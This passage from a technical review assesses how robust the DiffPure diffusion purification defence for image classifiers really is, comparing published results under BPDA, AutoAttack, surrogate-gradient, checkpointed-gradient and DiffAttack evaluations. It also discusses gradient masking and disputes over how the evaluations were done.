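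Three of the six rival classifiers were each trained against one of the attacks. The other three were designed for broader protection. PAT-self, from Laidlaw and colleagues, trains against changes that are small by a learned measure of visual similarity. Dolatabadi and colleagues developed ADV. CRAIG and ADV. GRADMATCH. The rivals' figures come from their own papers.

| Defence | Standard | l-infinity | l-2 | StAdv | Lowest of the three |
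|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Trained against l-2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| ADV. CRAIG | 83.2% | 40.0% | 33.9% | 49.6% | 33.9% |
| ADV. GRADMATCH | 83.1% | 39.2% | 34.1% | 48.9% | 34.1% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

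DiffPure beats the best of the broader defences by 30.0 points on l-infinity attacks, 36.0 on l-2 and 5.4 on StAdv. On each attack, it also beats the defence trained specifically against that attack, by 21.0, 23.1 and 1.1 points respectively.

These are the paper's largest margins over adversarial training, but they partly reflect the choice of baselines. The baseline trained against l-infinity attacks keeps 49.0% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 at the same budget. DiffPure scores about 70% with either classifier, so most of its 21-point lead would disappear against the stronger model. The test is better evidence of DiffPure's breadth, since no baseline in the table keeps even 35% against all three attacks. The baselines' weakness outside their own threat models doesn't depend on the method used to compute DiffPure's gradients.

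### Comparisons with other purifiers

AutoAttack was impractical for most earlier purifiers, so Nie and colleagues compared them with DiffPure under BPDA and EOT. On CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (2018) | 95.00% | 9.00% |
| Masking random pixels and reconstructing the image (2019) | 94.00% | 15.00% |
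| Energy-based model with Langevin sampling (2021) | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues (2021) | 86.14% | 70.01% |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.075$ | 91.03% | 77.43% |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.1$ | 89.02% | 81.40% |

The best DiffPure result is 11.39 points above the best earlier one (11.31 in the paper's text). DiffPure also has higher standard accuracy than the two 2021 purifiers, so it did not gain robustness by damaging clean images more than they did.

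The attack was weak, however. With the same classifier, budget and $t^*$, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 70.64%, nearly 11 points below the BPDA figure. The table compares the purifiers under one common attack but does not establish how robust any of them is.

For CelebA-HQ, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers based on two other image generators, NVAE and StyleGAN2. NVAE encodes the image and then decodes it. StyleGAN2 generates a face from a code, so the purifier must first find a code that reproduces the input, using optimization, a separate encoder network, or an encoder followed by optimization. They again used the BPDA attack with EOT, at an l-infinity budget of 16/255.

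| Purifier | Eyeglasses, standard | Eyeglasses, robust | Smiling, standard | Smiling, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43% | 0.00% | 93.55% | 0.00% |
| StyleGAN2, optimization | 97.76% | 10.80% | 93.49% | 3.41% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimization | 99.37% | 26.37% | 93.68% | 0.78% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 93.95% | 75.00% | 90.55% | 40.40% |
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.5$ | 93.77% | 90.63% | 87.62% | 59.12% |

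The purifiers with the highest standard accuracy have very low robust accuracy, probably because a generator that reproduces its input closely also reproduces the perturbation. Adding optimization to the StyleGAN2 encoder made the reconstruction more faithful, and robust accuracy fell from 75.00% to 26.37% for eyeglasses and from 40.40% to 0.78% for smiling. DiffPure avoids reproducing the perturbation because its noise hides fine detail before reconstruction starts.

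DiffPure leads by 15.63 points for eyeglasses and 18.72 for smiling (18.78 in the text). The smiling result is less impressive than it looks. The classifier only decides whether a person is smiling, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time under any attack, and DiffPure does about nine points better than that.

Nie and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, a CIFAR-10 model that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with extra data. Under AutoAttack, the combination had higher robust accuracy than either defence alone, for both l-infinity and l-2 attacks. The gain over DiffPure with an ordinary classifier was larger for l-2, where adversarial training alone was about as good as DiffPure. Nie and colleagues concluded that adding DiffPure could improve an existing robust classifier. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*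 later found that, under attacks using direct gradients, purification made two adversarially trained classifiers less robust.

### Checks for gradient masking

The comparisons with adversarial training use the same attack on both defenses, but the attacker can compute an exact gradient only for the adversarially trained classifier, which is deterministic. DiffPure is a random process, and the attacker has only an approximate gradient for it. Both robust accuracies are upper estimates, and DiffPure's may be much further above the true value. The choice of attack can also decide which approach looks better. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarial training did better under PGD with EOT, while purification did better under AutoAttack.

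Gradient masking is the general name for this problem, in which a defence looks strong because its gradients mislead the attacker, but a better attack would find adversarial examples. Nie and colleagues ran two checks for it, following a published checklist for defences that act at test time. In a separate experiment, they attacked the diffusion model on its own. The table below compares the results with the main figures. APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, here with 20 EOT samples. The CIFAR-10 columns are for WideResNet-28-10 and the ImageNet column is for ResNet-50.

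| Attack on DiffPure | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l-2 | ImageNet, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard accuracy) | 89.02% | 91.03% | 67.79% |
| AutoAttack transferred from the bare classifier | 89.58% | 90.37% | 67.01% |
| Square Attack | 85.42% | 88.02% | 62.88% |
| APGD on the diffusion model alone | 85.04% | 90.82% | – |
| APGD on the whole defence | 75.91% | 84.83% | – |
| AutoAttack on the whole defence | 70.64% | 78.58% | 40.93% |

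To test transferred attacks, Nie and colleagues first ran AutoAttack on the classifier without DiffPure. The attack reduced accuracy to zero in all three tests. They then passed the attacked images through DiffPure, and accuracy was within a percentage point of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations, it was slightly higher than standard accuracy, probably because the 512 images do not perfectly represent the test set.

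This shows that DiffPure removes perturbations designed without taking it into account. An attacker who used the adjoint gradients reduced accuracy by a further 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet, so those gradients contain information useful to an attacker.

Withstanding non-adaptive attacks is a low standard for a defence. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, argues that researchers have already solved this problem. Of more than 200 papers on defences, he writes, well over half present one that works when the attacker is limited to existing algorithms. He compares repeatedly adjusting a system to stop the previous attack to replacing one simple substitution cipher with another, which defeats the last attack without making the system secure.

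Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. A white-box attacker has more information and should do better, so if Square Attack did better, something would be wrong with the gradients used in the white-box attack.

DiffPure passed this check by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations, Square Attack left 85.42% accuracy, nearly 15 points more than AutoAttack did. The attack was working, since it reduced the accuracy of the classifier without DiffPure to 0.33%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the results directly show DiffPure is insensitive to gradient masking.

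This conclusion is too strong. Failing the check would have been good evidence of masking, but passing it shows only that the gradient attack did better than a gradient-free search. Any AutoAttack result below 85.42% would have passed, whether it was 84% or 40%.

Square Attack is also at a disadvantage against a randomised defence. To decide whether to keep a patch, it compares the loss before and after the change, but DiffPure draws new noise for each query. A useless patch may seem to help because of a lucky draw, and the attack may reject a useful one. High accuracy under Square Attack can therefore mean that the search failed rather than that adversarial examples are rare. For example, the eight-round purification schedule described earlier lost almost no accuracy under Square Attack but more than a third of it under PGD with EOT.

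Nie and colleagues also tested an attack that targets only the diffusion model and ignores the classifier. They used APGD to maximize the mean squared difference between the diffusion model's input and its output. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations, accuracy was 85.04% under this attack, compared with 75.91% when APGD attacked the whole defence. With l-2 perturbations, the attack had almost no effect.

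One reason may be that the objective treats all changes to the image alike. An attacker can score well by making the purifier change the background or the brightness, even if the object stays recognisable. The experiment shows that the purifier is hard to disrupt with this objective and that an attacker benefits from using the classifier's gradient. It does not test gradient quality, because both attacks pass their gradients through the same diffusion model and errors in the adjoint computation would weaken both.

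### Why passing was not enough

All of these experiments compare one attack with another, without checking the attacker's gradient against the correct one. An attack can beat several poorly informed alternatives and still be far from the best possible.

A simple calculation (not from the paper) shows how much strength an attack could lose unnoticed. Let $g$ be the correct gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, the loss rises by approximately

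$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. Now suppose that the computed gradient has the wrong sign in a share $r$ of the entries, spread evenly over large and small ones. Those entries lower the loss instead of raising it, and the total rise is only

$$(1-2r)\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

With a quarter of the gradient signs wrong, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 would achieve only what one with accurate signs could achieve with 4/255. The gradients would still be much better than none, so the attack could easily beat both a transferred perturbation and a random search.

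The 2022 experiments don't include a test with larger budgets, which would have been useful. With an l-infinity budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no defence can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy stays well above that level, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that certainly exist. Such a test would still mainly detect severe gradient masking, because moderately inaccurate gradients may be good enough when the budget is very large.

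### When STANDARD beat RAND

Nie and colleagues mention that STANDARD was the stronger version of AutoAttack "in a few cases" but don't say which. The main CIFAR-10 result was apparently not one of these cases, since another table in the paper lists the same figure, 70.64%, for RAND.

Reporting the lower accuracy was better than relying on one version, but the result was also a reason to examine the attack more closely. If the gradients were accurate apart from random noise, RAND's averaging should give its PGD attacks a clear advantage over STANDARD's.

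Averaging helps only with one kind of error. Suppose that a gradient entry has a systematic error $b$ and random noise with variance $v$. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ independent runs is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{n}.$$

With $n=20$, the random part shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while the systematic part stays the same. If the adjoint method makes similar errors on every run, averaging 20 samples gives a more stable version of the wrong gradient. Large systematic errors would therefore make the benefit from averaging small, but a small benefit does not prove that these errors were large.

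One less worrying explanation is that STANDARD includes a form of PGD that targets particular wrong classes, which may find adversarial examples that the attacks in RAND miss even with perfect gradients. Another is that STANDARD has four attacks, so it gets more attempts, and against a random defence some attempts succeed because of an unlucky noise draw. A more serious possibility is that Square Attack succeeded on images where both forms of PGD had failed. That would point to masking on those images, even though Square Attack was much weaker overall.

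Results for each member of the ensemble on each image would have helped to separate these explanations and allowed a stricter score. Nie and colleagues took the lower of two overall accuracies, but an image that withstands one version may fail under the other. If each version fooled 30% of the images, and 25% of the images were fooled by both, the lower accuracy would be 70%, but only 65% of the images would have withstood both.

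The APGD figures also suggest that the attack missed some successful perturbations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.91% under APGD alone with 20 EOT samples, and 70.64% under RAND, which adds APGD with a second loss function. The added attack therefore seems to have caused about 27 more of the 512 images to be misclassified, although new random draws may account for some of them.

AutoAttack was still a reasonable choice in 2022. Croce and Hein had designed it to work across many classifiers without tuning, and their tests included random defences. Using it also made DiffPure's results comparable with those on RobustBench. But they developed it two years before DiffPure, and its default settings were not designed for a purifier with 100 random denoising steps. *Robust Evaluation* notes that AutoAttack may not be ideal for random defences, although many studies of purification relied on it. In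 *ADBM*, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their longer PGD attack with full gradients takes a lot of computation, but they consider it worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security about DiffPure.

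## The robustness measured with better gradients

In 2023, researchers began to attack DiffPure with ordinary backpropagation instead of the adjoint method. One way to fit this into memory is to use a surrogate process, a purifier with fewer, longer denoising steps, only to compute the gradients. Another is gradient checkpointing, which uses the real purifier but saves only the image after each step and recomputes the other intermediate values when needed. With these gradients, attackers reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to about 45% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

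### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate process in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. DiffPure takes 100 steps of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, so Lee and Kim built a copy with 20 steps of 0.005, which is short enough for backpropagation. Each attack iteration has four parts:

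1. Add noise to the current image, purify it with the 20-step copy and classify the result.
2. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier and all 20 steps.
3. Do this 20 times with new noise and average the gradients (EOT).
4. Take one PGD step in the direction of the signs.

After the last iteration, the attacker submits the image to the real 100-step defence, and only that result counts. The gradient is exact for the copy but approximate for DiffPure.

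Lee and Kim tested how much the approximation matters by making the copy shorter. They also attacked a version of the purifier that adds no noise while denoising, called the probability flow ODE:

$$d\hat{x}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}+s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big]\,dt.$$

This version took only 10 steps, so they could compute its exact gradient and compare it with a surrogate.

| Purifier | Steps in the attack | Gradient error in the Gaussian example | Robust accuracy |
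|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 20 | −14% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 10 | −32% | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 4 | −80% | 62.93% |
| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | 10 (exact) | none | 35.96% |
| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | 4 | −13% | 36.41% |

The third column is calculated from the Gaussian example in the earlier sections, with a data variance of 0.01 and simple Euler steps, rather than taken from a published result. It gives the difference between the attack's gradient and the purifier's exact gradient. These errors match the attack results well. For the ODE, where the error is small, a four-step surrogate is nearly as good as the exact gradient, but it is much too coarse for DiffPure.

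The ODE also allows a direct test of the adjoint method, which the 2022 checks lacked. With the same defence, attack and step size, PGD left 70.47% robust accuracy using adjoint gradients and 35.96% using exact gradients. But the steps were ten times as long as DiffPure's, which makes it harder for the adjoint method to retrace the images, so the gap does not measure the size of the error in DiffPure itself.

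A surrogate can even use a different sampler from the defence. When a five-step purifier used DDPM, the attack left 44.77% robust accuracy with DDPM gradients and 46.68% with DDIM gradients. When the purifier used DDIM, robust accuracy was 37.15% with DDIM gradients and 40.51% with DDPM gradients.

### Results with surrogate gradients

Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 iterations with 20 EOT samples on 512 CIFAR-10 images. For DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 74.38% under adjoint gradients and 46.84% under surrogate gradients. The two attacks were otherwise the same, so the 27.5-point difference comes from the gradients.

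AutoAttack gained much less from the better gradients. With surrogate gradients it reduced robust accuracy to 63.60%, only seven points below the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had measured with adjoint gradients. PGD was now the stronger attack by nearly 17 points. AutoAttack had been slightly stronger with adjoint gradients, although the two adjoint figures come from different studies.

It is unclear why PGD did so much better. It ran for twice as many iterations as AutoAttack, but more iterations helped little in later tests. AutoAttack may also have kept weaker adversarial examples. Against a randomised defence, an image can count as adversarial after one unlucky noise draw, even if the attack could still make it much stronger.

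At an l-2 budget of 0.5, surrogate gradients did not lower the 2022 result. Robust accuracy was 79.45% under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack, compared with the 78.58% reported by Nie and colleagues. One likely reason is that this budget is small. The largest l-infinity perturbation is about 3.5 times as long, so gradient errors can have a larger effect there.

On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 38.71%, about two points below the 2022 figure of 40.93%. This attack was much weaker than the one on CIFAR-10. It ran for only 20 iterations, and Lee and Kim could fit at most ten denoising steps into memory in their ImageNet experiments, while DiffPure takes 150 steps on that dataset.

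They recommend PGD with EOT and backpropagation through the full defence. If that does not fit into memory, they recommend a surrogate rather than the adjoint method. Even short chains are slow to attack. They estimate that one CIFAR-10 experiment with 30 denoising steps takes almost ten days on an A100 GPU.

### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing avoids the surrogate's approximation. The program first runs all 100 denoising steps and saves only the image after each one. It then works backwards. For each step, it loads the saved image, recomputes that single step, passes the gradient through it and frees the memory. With the notation of the adjoint section, where $M_k$ is the matrix of derivatives for one step, the gradient $g_k$ at step $k$ is

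$$g_k=M_k^{\top}g_{k-1},\qquad g_0=\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\mathcal{L}.$$

Checkpointing applies the chain rule, so it gives the exact gradient of the 100-step program. Unlike the adjoint method, it does not have to reconstruct the images.

Each gradient is exact only for one set of random numbers. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all noise draws, and the average of 20 exact gradients is still only an estimate of the gradient of that loss.

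Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that their checkpointed gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million. On an energy-based purifier, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Checkpointing used the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps, but was about half as fast because it computes every step twice.

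Du and colleagues also timed the attacks on DiffPure. On the same hardware, an attack took about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image with checkpointing, 23 minutes with the adjoint and 4 minutes with a surrogate. Checkpointing is more accurate than the adjoint as well as faster.

### DiffAttack

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, had already applied the same principle to diffusion purifiers. Their segment-wise algorithm also saves the images and rebuilds one step at a time. To pass the gradient through a step $f$, it computes the number

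$$S_k=g_{k-1}\cdot f(\hat{x}_k)$$

with $g_{k-1}$ held constant, and differentiates it with respect to $\hat{x}_k$. The derivative is $M_k^\top g_{k-1}$, the same as in ordinary checkpointing. The fresh noise in a denoising step does not depend on the image, so it has no effect on this derivative. On a single graphics processor, the algorithm handled 1,000 diffusion steps, while storing the whole computation failed before 30.

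Kang and colleagues also changed what the attack tries to maximize. They were concerned that gradients might vanish or explode on the way through thousands of network layers. They therefore added a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\omega(t)\,d(x_t,\hat{x}_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at time $t$ in the forward process, $\hat{x}_t$ is the image at the same time in the reverse process, $d$ is the distance between them and $\omega(t)$ is a weight. The attacker maximizes this "deviated-reconstruction loss" to make the two paths diverge. Because the loss compares images at intermediate times, part of the gradient passes through fewer steps to reach the input.

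A theorem in the same work is meant to show that a large deviation between the two paths implies a badly estimated score. It bounds the total variation distance between the forward and reverse images by an expression that grows with the score error. But the bound also contains the maximum length of the true score, which is large. If that length is 100, a modest value for noisy CIFAR-10 images, the first term alone works out to about 47 at $t^*=0.1$ with the usual noise schedule. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound this large does not restrict it.

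The attack ran for 100 iterations with 20 EOT samples. On CIFAR-10 it lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with WideResNet-28-10 and from 71.29% to 45.31% with WideResNet-70-16. When the l-infinity budget was halved to 4/255, accuracy fell less, from 82.81% to 71.88% with WideResNet-28-10 and from 81.25% to 75.00% with WideResNet-70-16. Unlike Lee and Kim, Kang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell substantially under l-2 attacks, from 78.58% to 64.06% with WideResNet-28-10.

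On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 40.93% to 28.13% with ResNet-50, from 44.39% to 31.25% with WideResNet-50-2, and from 43.18% to 32.81% with the vision transformer DeiT-S.

### Plain PGD with exact gradients

The additional loss was unnecessary for a strong attack. In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues used PGD with only the usual classification loss, computed the gradients by checkpointing, and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.83%. They do not name the classifier beside this result, but the older figures they compare it with are for WideResNet-70-16.

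They also tested whether more computation would strengthen the attack. With 40 EOT samples instead of 20, robust accuracy was 45.64%, and with 400 iterations instead of 200 it was 46.16%. Both results are within the variation between runs, about 1.3 points. This suggests that more computation would not help this attack much, although a different attack might still find more adversarial examples.

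Their comparison also includes 53.52% from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier by applying Bayes' rule to obtain class probabilities from it. Li and colleagues estimate that this method takes thousands of times as much computation per image as purification.

The most recent results come from Du and colleagues, who attacked DiffPure with 100 iterations and 20 EOT samples on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They report two scores for each attack: one from a single purification per image, and one from averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications. With WideResNet-28-10, PGD left 43.53% with a single purification and 41.76% with 50. APGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, left 45.69% and 42.75%. (These are the values in their tables. Their text swaps the two figures for 50 purifications.)

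The two attacks differ here by at most about two points, compared with 17 in Lee and Kim's tests. APGD can evidently attack DiffPure, so AutoAttack was probably weak in 2023 because of how it was set up. One difference is that Du and colleagues kept the APGD image with the highest loss. In an example they show, the image had a much lower loss when the defence first misclassified it than later in the attack.

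The ImageNet evaluation used 100 images and 50 PGD iterations. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 24% with ResNet-50 and 33% with WideResNet-50-2 when it purified each image once, and 22% and 34% when it purified each image 50 times.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main results for DiffPure. WRN stands for WideResNet, and "SDE" is DiffPure's original solver. The l-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the l-2 budget is 0.5. For Du and colleagues, the figure in brackets comes from 50 purifications per image. A dash marks details that Li and colleagues do not list for the result by Chen and colleagues.

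| Test | Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Iterations × EOT | Images | Solver | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WRN-28-10 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 70.64% |
| | Lee and Kim | BPDA | Identity | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 81.45% |
| | Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 200 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 74.38% |
| | Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 63.60% |
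| | Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 46.84% |
| | Kang and colleagues | APGD with added loss | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 512 (stated) | SDE | 46.88% |
| | Du and colleagues | BPDA | Identity | 100 × 20 | 510 | SDE | 80.39% (86.08%) |
| | Du and colleagues | DiffAttack, retested | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 510 | SDE | 55.49% (61.57%) |
| | Du and colleagues | APGD | Exact | 100 × 20 | 510 | SDE | 45.69% (42.75%) |
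| | Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 100 × 20 | 510 | SDE | 43.53% (41.76%) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WRN-70-16 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 71.29% |
| | Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 51.13% |
| | Kang and colleagues | APGD with added loss | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 512 (stated) | SDE | 45.31% |
| | Li and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 200 × 20 | 512 | DDPM | 45.83% |
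| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | Chen and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | 53.52% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2, WRN-28-10 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 78.58% |
| | Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 79.45% |
| | Kang and colleagues | APGD with added loss | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 512 (stated) | SDE | 64.06% |
| | Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 100 × 20 | 510 | SDE | 70.00% (77.65%) |
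| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 40.93% |
| | Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 20 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 38.71% |
| | Kang and colleagues | APGD with added loss | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 512 (stated) | SDE | 28.13% |
| | Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 50 × 20 | 100 | SDE | 24% (22%) |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 100 × 20 | 512 | SDE | 44.39% |
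| | Kang and colleagues | APGD with added loss | Disputed | 100 × 20 | 512 (stated) | SDE | 31.25% |
| | Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 50 × 20 | 100 | SDE | 33% (34%) |

Lee and Kim's two PGD results for WRN-28-10, 74.38% and 46.84%, differ only in the gradient used, so the gradient accounts for the drop. Comparing Lee and Kim with Li and colleagues on WRN-70-16 gives a rough idea of how much the surrogate weakens the attack. With the same numbers of iterations and EOT samples, exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by a further 5.3 points. Differences in image samples and solvers may account for some of this, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

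On WRN-28-10 with a single purification, exact gradients were 3.3 points better than the surrogate, but that difference is too small to be sure of with separate samples of about 500 images. The four-point difference between the l-infinity results of Kang and colleagues and Du and colleagues for ResNet-50 is no more certain, because the standard error with 100 images is about four points.

Du and colleagues' ImageNet images were also easier than average. The undefended classifiers got 90% of them right, so the difficulty of the images can't explain why DiffPure did so much worse in their test than in 2022.

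### The dispute over DiffAttack

Du and colleagues retested DiffAttack with the published code and obtained a robust accuracy of 55.49% with a single purification and 61.57% with 50, against the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had published. They argue that DiffAttack looked stronger than it was because it counted an image as a success as soon as the defence misclassified it once, so some of those successes depended on an unlucky noise draw. They instead save the attacked images and test them again with new noise.

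Kang and colleagues present the segment-wise algorithm as a way to backpropagate through the whole purifier. But according to Du and colleagues, the code uses it only for purifiers built on DDPM and still relies on the adjoint method for DiffPure's stochastic equation. They also say that DiffAttack does not compute a true full gradient because of the added loss. This objection confuses whether the gradient is exact with whether the added term helps the attack. An attacker can compute the exact gradient of a loss that includes an additional term.

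Their tests on a DDPM purifier suggest that it does not. With a single purification, robust accuracy was 64.70% under DiffAttack and 40.20% under APGD with exact gradients of the classification loss. If the published algorithm works as described, both attacks had correct gradients, and the added loss probably pulled DiffAttack in a less useful direction. An error in the code could also explain the gap.

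The number of images may explain part of the disagreement about DiffPure. Kang and colleagues state that they used 512 images and averaged over three seeds, but all nine of their DiffAttack results on DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64 (46.88%, for example, is 30 out of 64), which would be a remarkable coincidence with 512 images. If they used only 64, the standard error would be about six points, and chance could account for the difference between 46.88% and the retested 55.49%. The 61.57% figure is less comparable because it comes from averaging over 50 purifications.

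Measuring robust accuracy on a small sample can change the result substantially. When Du and colleagues ran three l-infinity PGD attacks on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy with a single purification averaged 54.44%, almost 11 points higher than on their full set of 510.

Even without the DiffAttack results, exact-gradient attacks by two separate groups put DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 42% and 46%, so this estimate does not depend on how the dispute ends.

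Du and colleagues retested PGD with adjoint gradients and measured 88.33% robust accuracy with a single purification, whereas Lee and Kim had measured 74.38%. Du and colleagues state that they used 100 images, but their percentages fit a sample of 60 (88.33% is 53 out of 60). Even with so few images, chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap, so the two implementations probably differed. Both groups still found the attack much weaker with adjoint gradients than with direct backpropagation.

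### Why BPDA overstates robustness

In tests by Lee and Kim and by Du and colleagues, DiffPure kept more than 80% robust accuracy against BPDA, nearly twice its robust accuracy against attacks with exact gradients. BPDA is weaker because it treats the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, and the purifier is far from the identity.

The Gaussian example shows what this costs the attacker (the following numbers are arithmetic, not a published result). Suppose that 90% of the squared length of the classifier's gradient lies in directions where the data variance is 0.01, and 10% in directions where it is 1. At $t^*=0.1$, about 8% of a perturbation survives in the first group and 90% in the second. For a fixed l-2 budget, the loss rises by

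$$0.9\times0.08+0.1\times0.90\approx0.16$$

times its rise without a purifier if the attacker follows the BPDA gradient, and by

$$\sqrt{0.9\times0.08^2+0.1\times0.90^2}\approx0.29$$

times if the attacker uses the exact one. BPDA therefore achieves only about 55% of the possible effect. In a real purifier the loss is probably greater, because the derivatives also change from image to image.

Other purifiers show the same pattern. For GDMP, which uses guidance towards the input, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with surrogate gradients. The robust accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' 2021 purifier fell from 66.91% to 33.48%, and that of DISCO, which predicts clean colour values from the surrounding pixels, fell from 47.18% to zero.

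Du and colleagues found a similarly large fall for an energy-based purifier with 1,500 Langevin steps, but they first had to change the network. One Langevin step is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k,$$

where $U$ is the energy, $\eta$ the step size and $z_k$ random noise. Its derivative is $I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x_k)$. The original network uses an activation function made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the derivative of the whole step is the identity. The exact gradient is then the same as the BPDA gradient and is just as uninformative.

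Du and colleagues trained a version with a smooth activation function and reduced its robust accuracy from 49.80% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients. Strictly, this result applies only to the new version. DiffPure does not need such a change for an exact-gradient attack, because its network outputs the score directly and the attack needs only the network's first derivative.

### DiffPure and adversarial training

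In 2022, DiffPure scored higher in robustness than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks and on ImageNet, but it scores lower on both when the attacks use better gradients. The table compares it with strong adversarially trained classifiers from the same studies. The DiffPure figures use a single purification per image and come from Du and colleagues, except for WRN-70-16 (Li and colleagues) and the SVHN house-number dataset (Lee and Kim).

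| Test | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, robust | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WRN-28-10 | 87.51% | 63.38% | 88.82% | 43.53% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.72% | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2, WRN-28-10 | 91.79% | 78.80% | 90.79% | 70.00% |
| SVHN, l-infinity, WRN-28-10 | 94.15% | 60.90% | 97.85% | 34.30% |
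| ImageNet, l-infinity, ResNet-50 | 63.86% | 39.11% | 75.00% | 24.00% |

The comparison uses a different attack for each approach where possible. AutoAttack works well against adversarially trained classifiers, which are deterministic, while PGD with EOT works better against DiffPure in most of these tests. The ImageNet figure for adversarial training comes from a 20-iteration PGD attack and is probably a little too high. DiffPure's standard accuracy on ImageNet is also too high for a fair comparison because it was measured on easier images.

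Testing both defenses only with AutoAttack would have hidden most of the difference in their robustness. In Lee and Kim's tests on WRN-28-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.38% for the adversarially trained classifier and 63.60% for DiffPure. Under PGD, it was 66.01% for the classifier and only 46.84% for DiffPure.

The strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, by Wang and colleagues (2023), also benefited greatly from diffusion models. According to Li and colleagues, its training set included about 50 million generated images. For l-infinity attacks, the diffusion model was therefore more useful as a source of training data than as a purifier. Using it this way also adds no computation when the classifier is run after training.

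DiffPure still does better than adversarially trained classifiers on attacks they were not trained against. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a five-step version of DiffPure averaged 49.1% robust accuracy over l-infinity, l-1 and l-2 attacks, while the best of four classifiers trained only against l-infinity attacks averaged 36.2%. The advantage is much smaller than the 2022 results suggested, but it remains when attacks use exact gradients.

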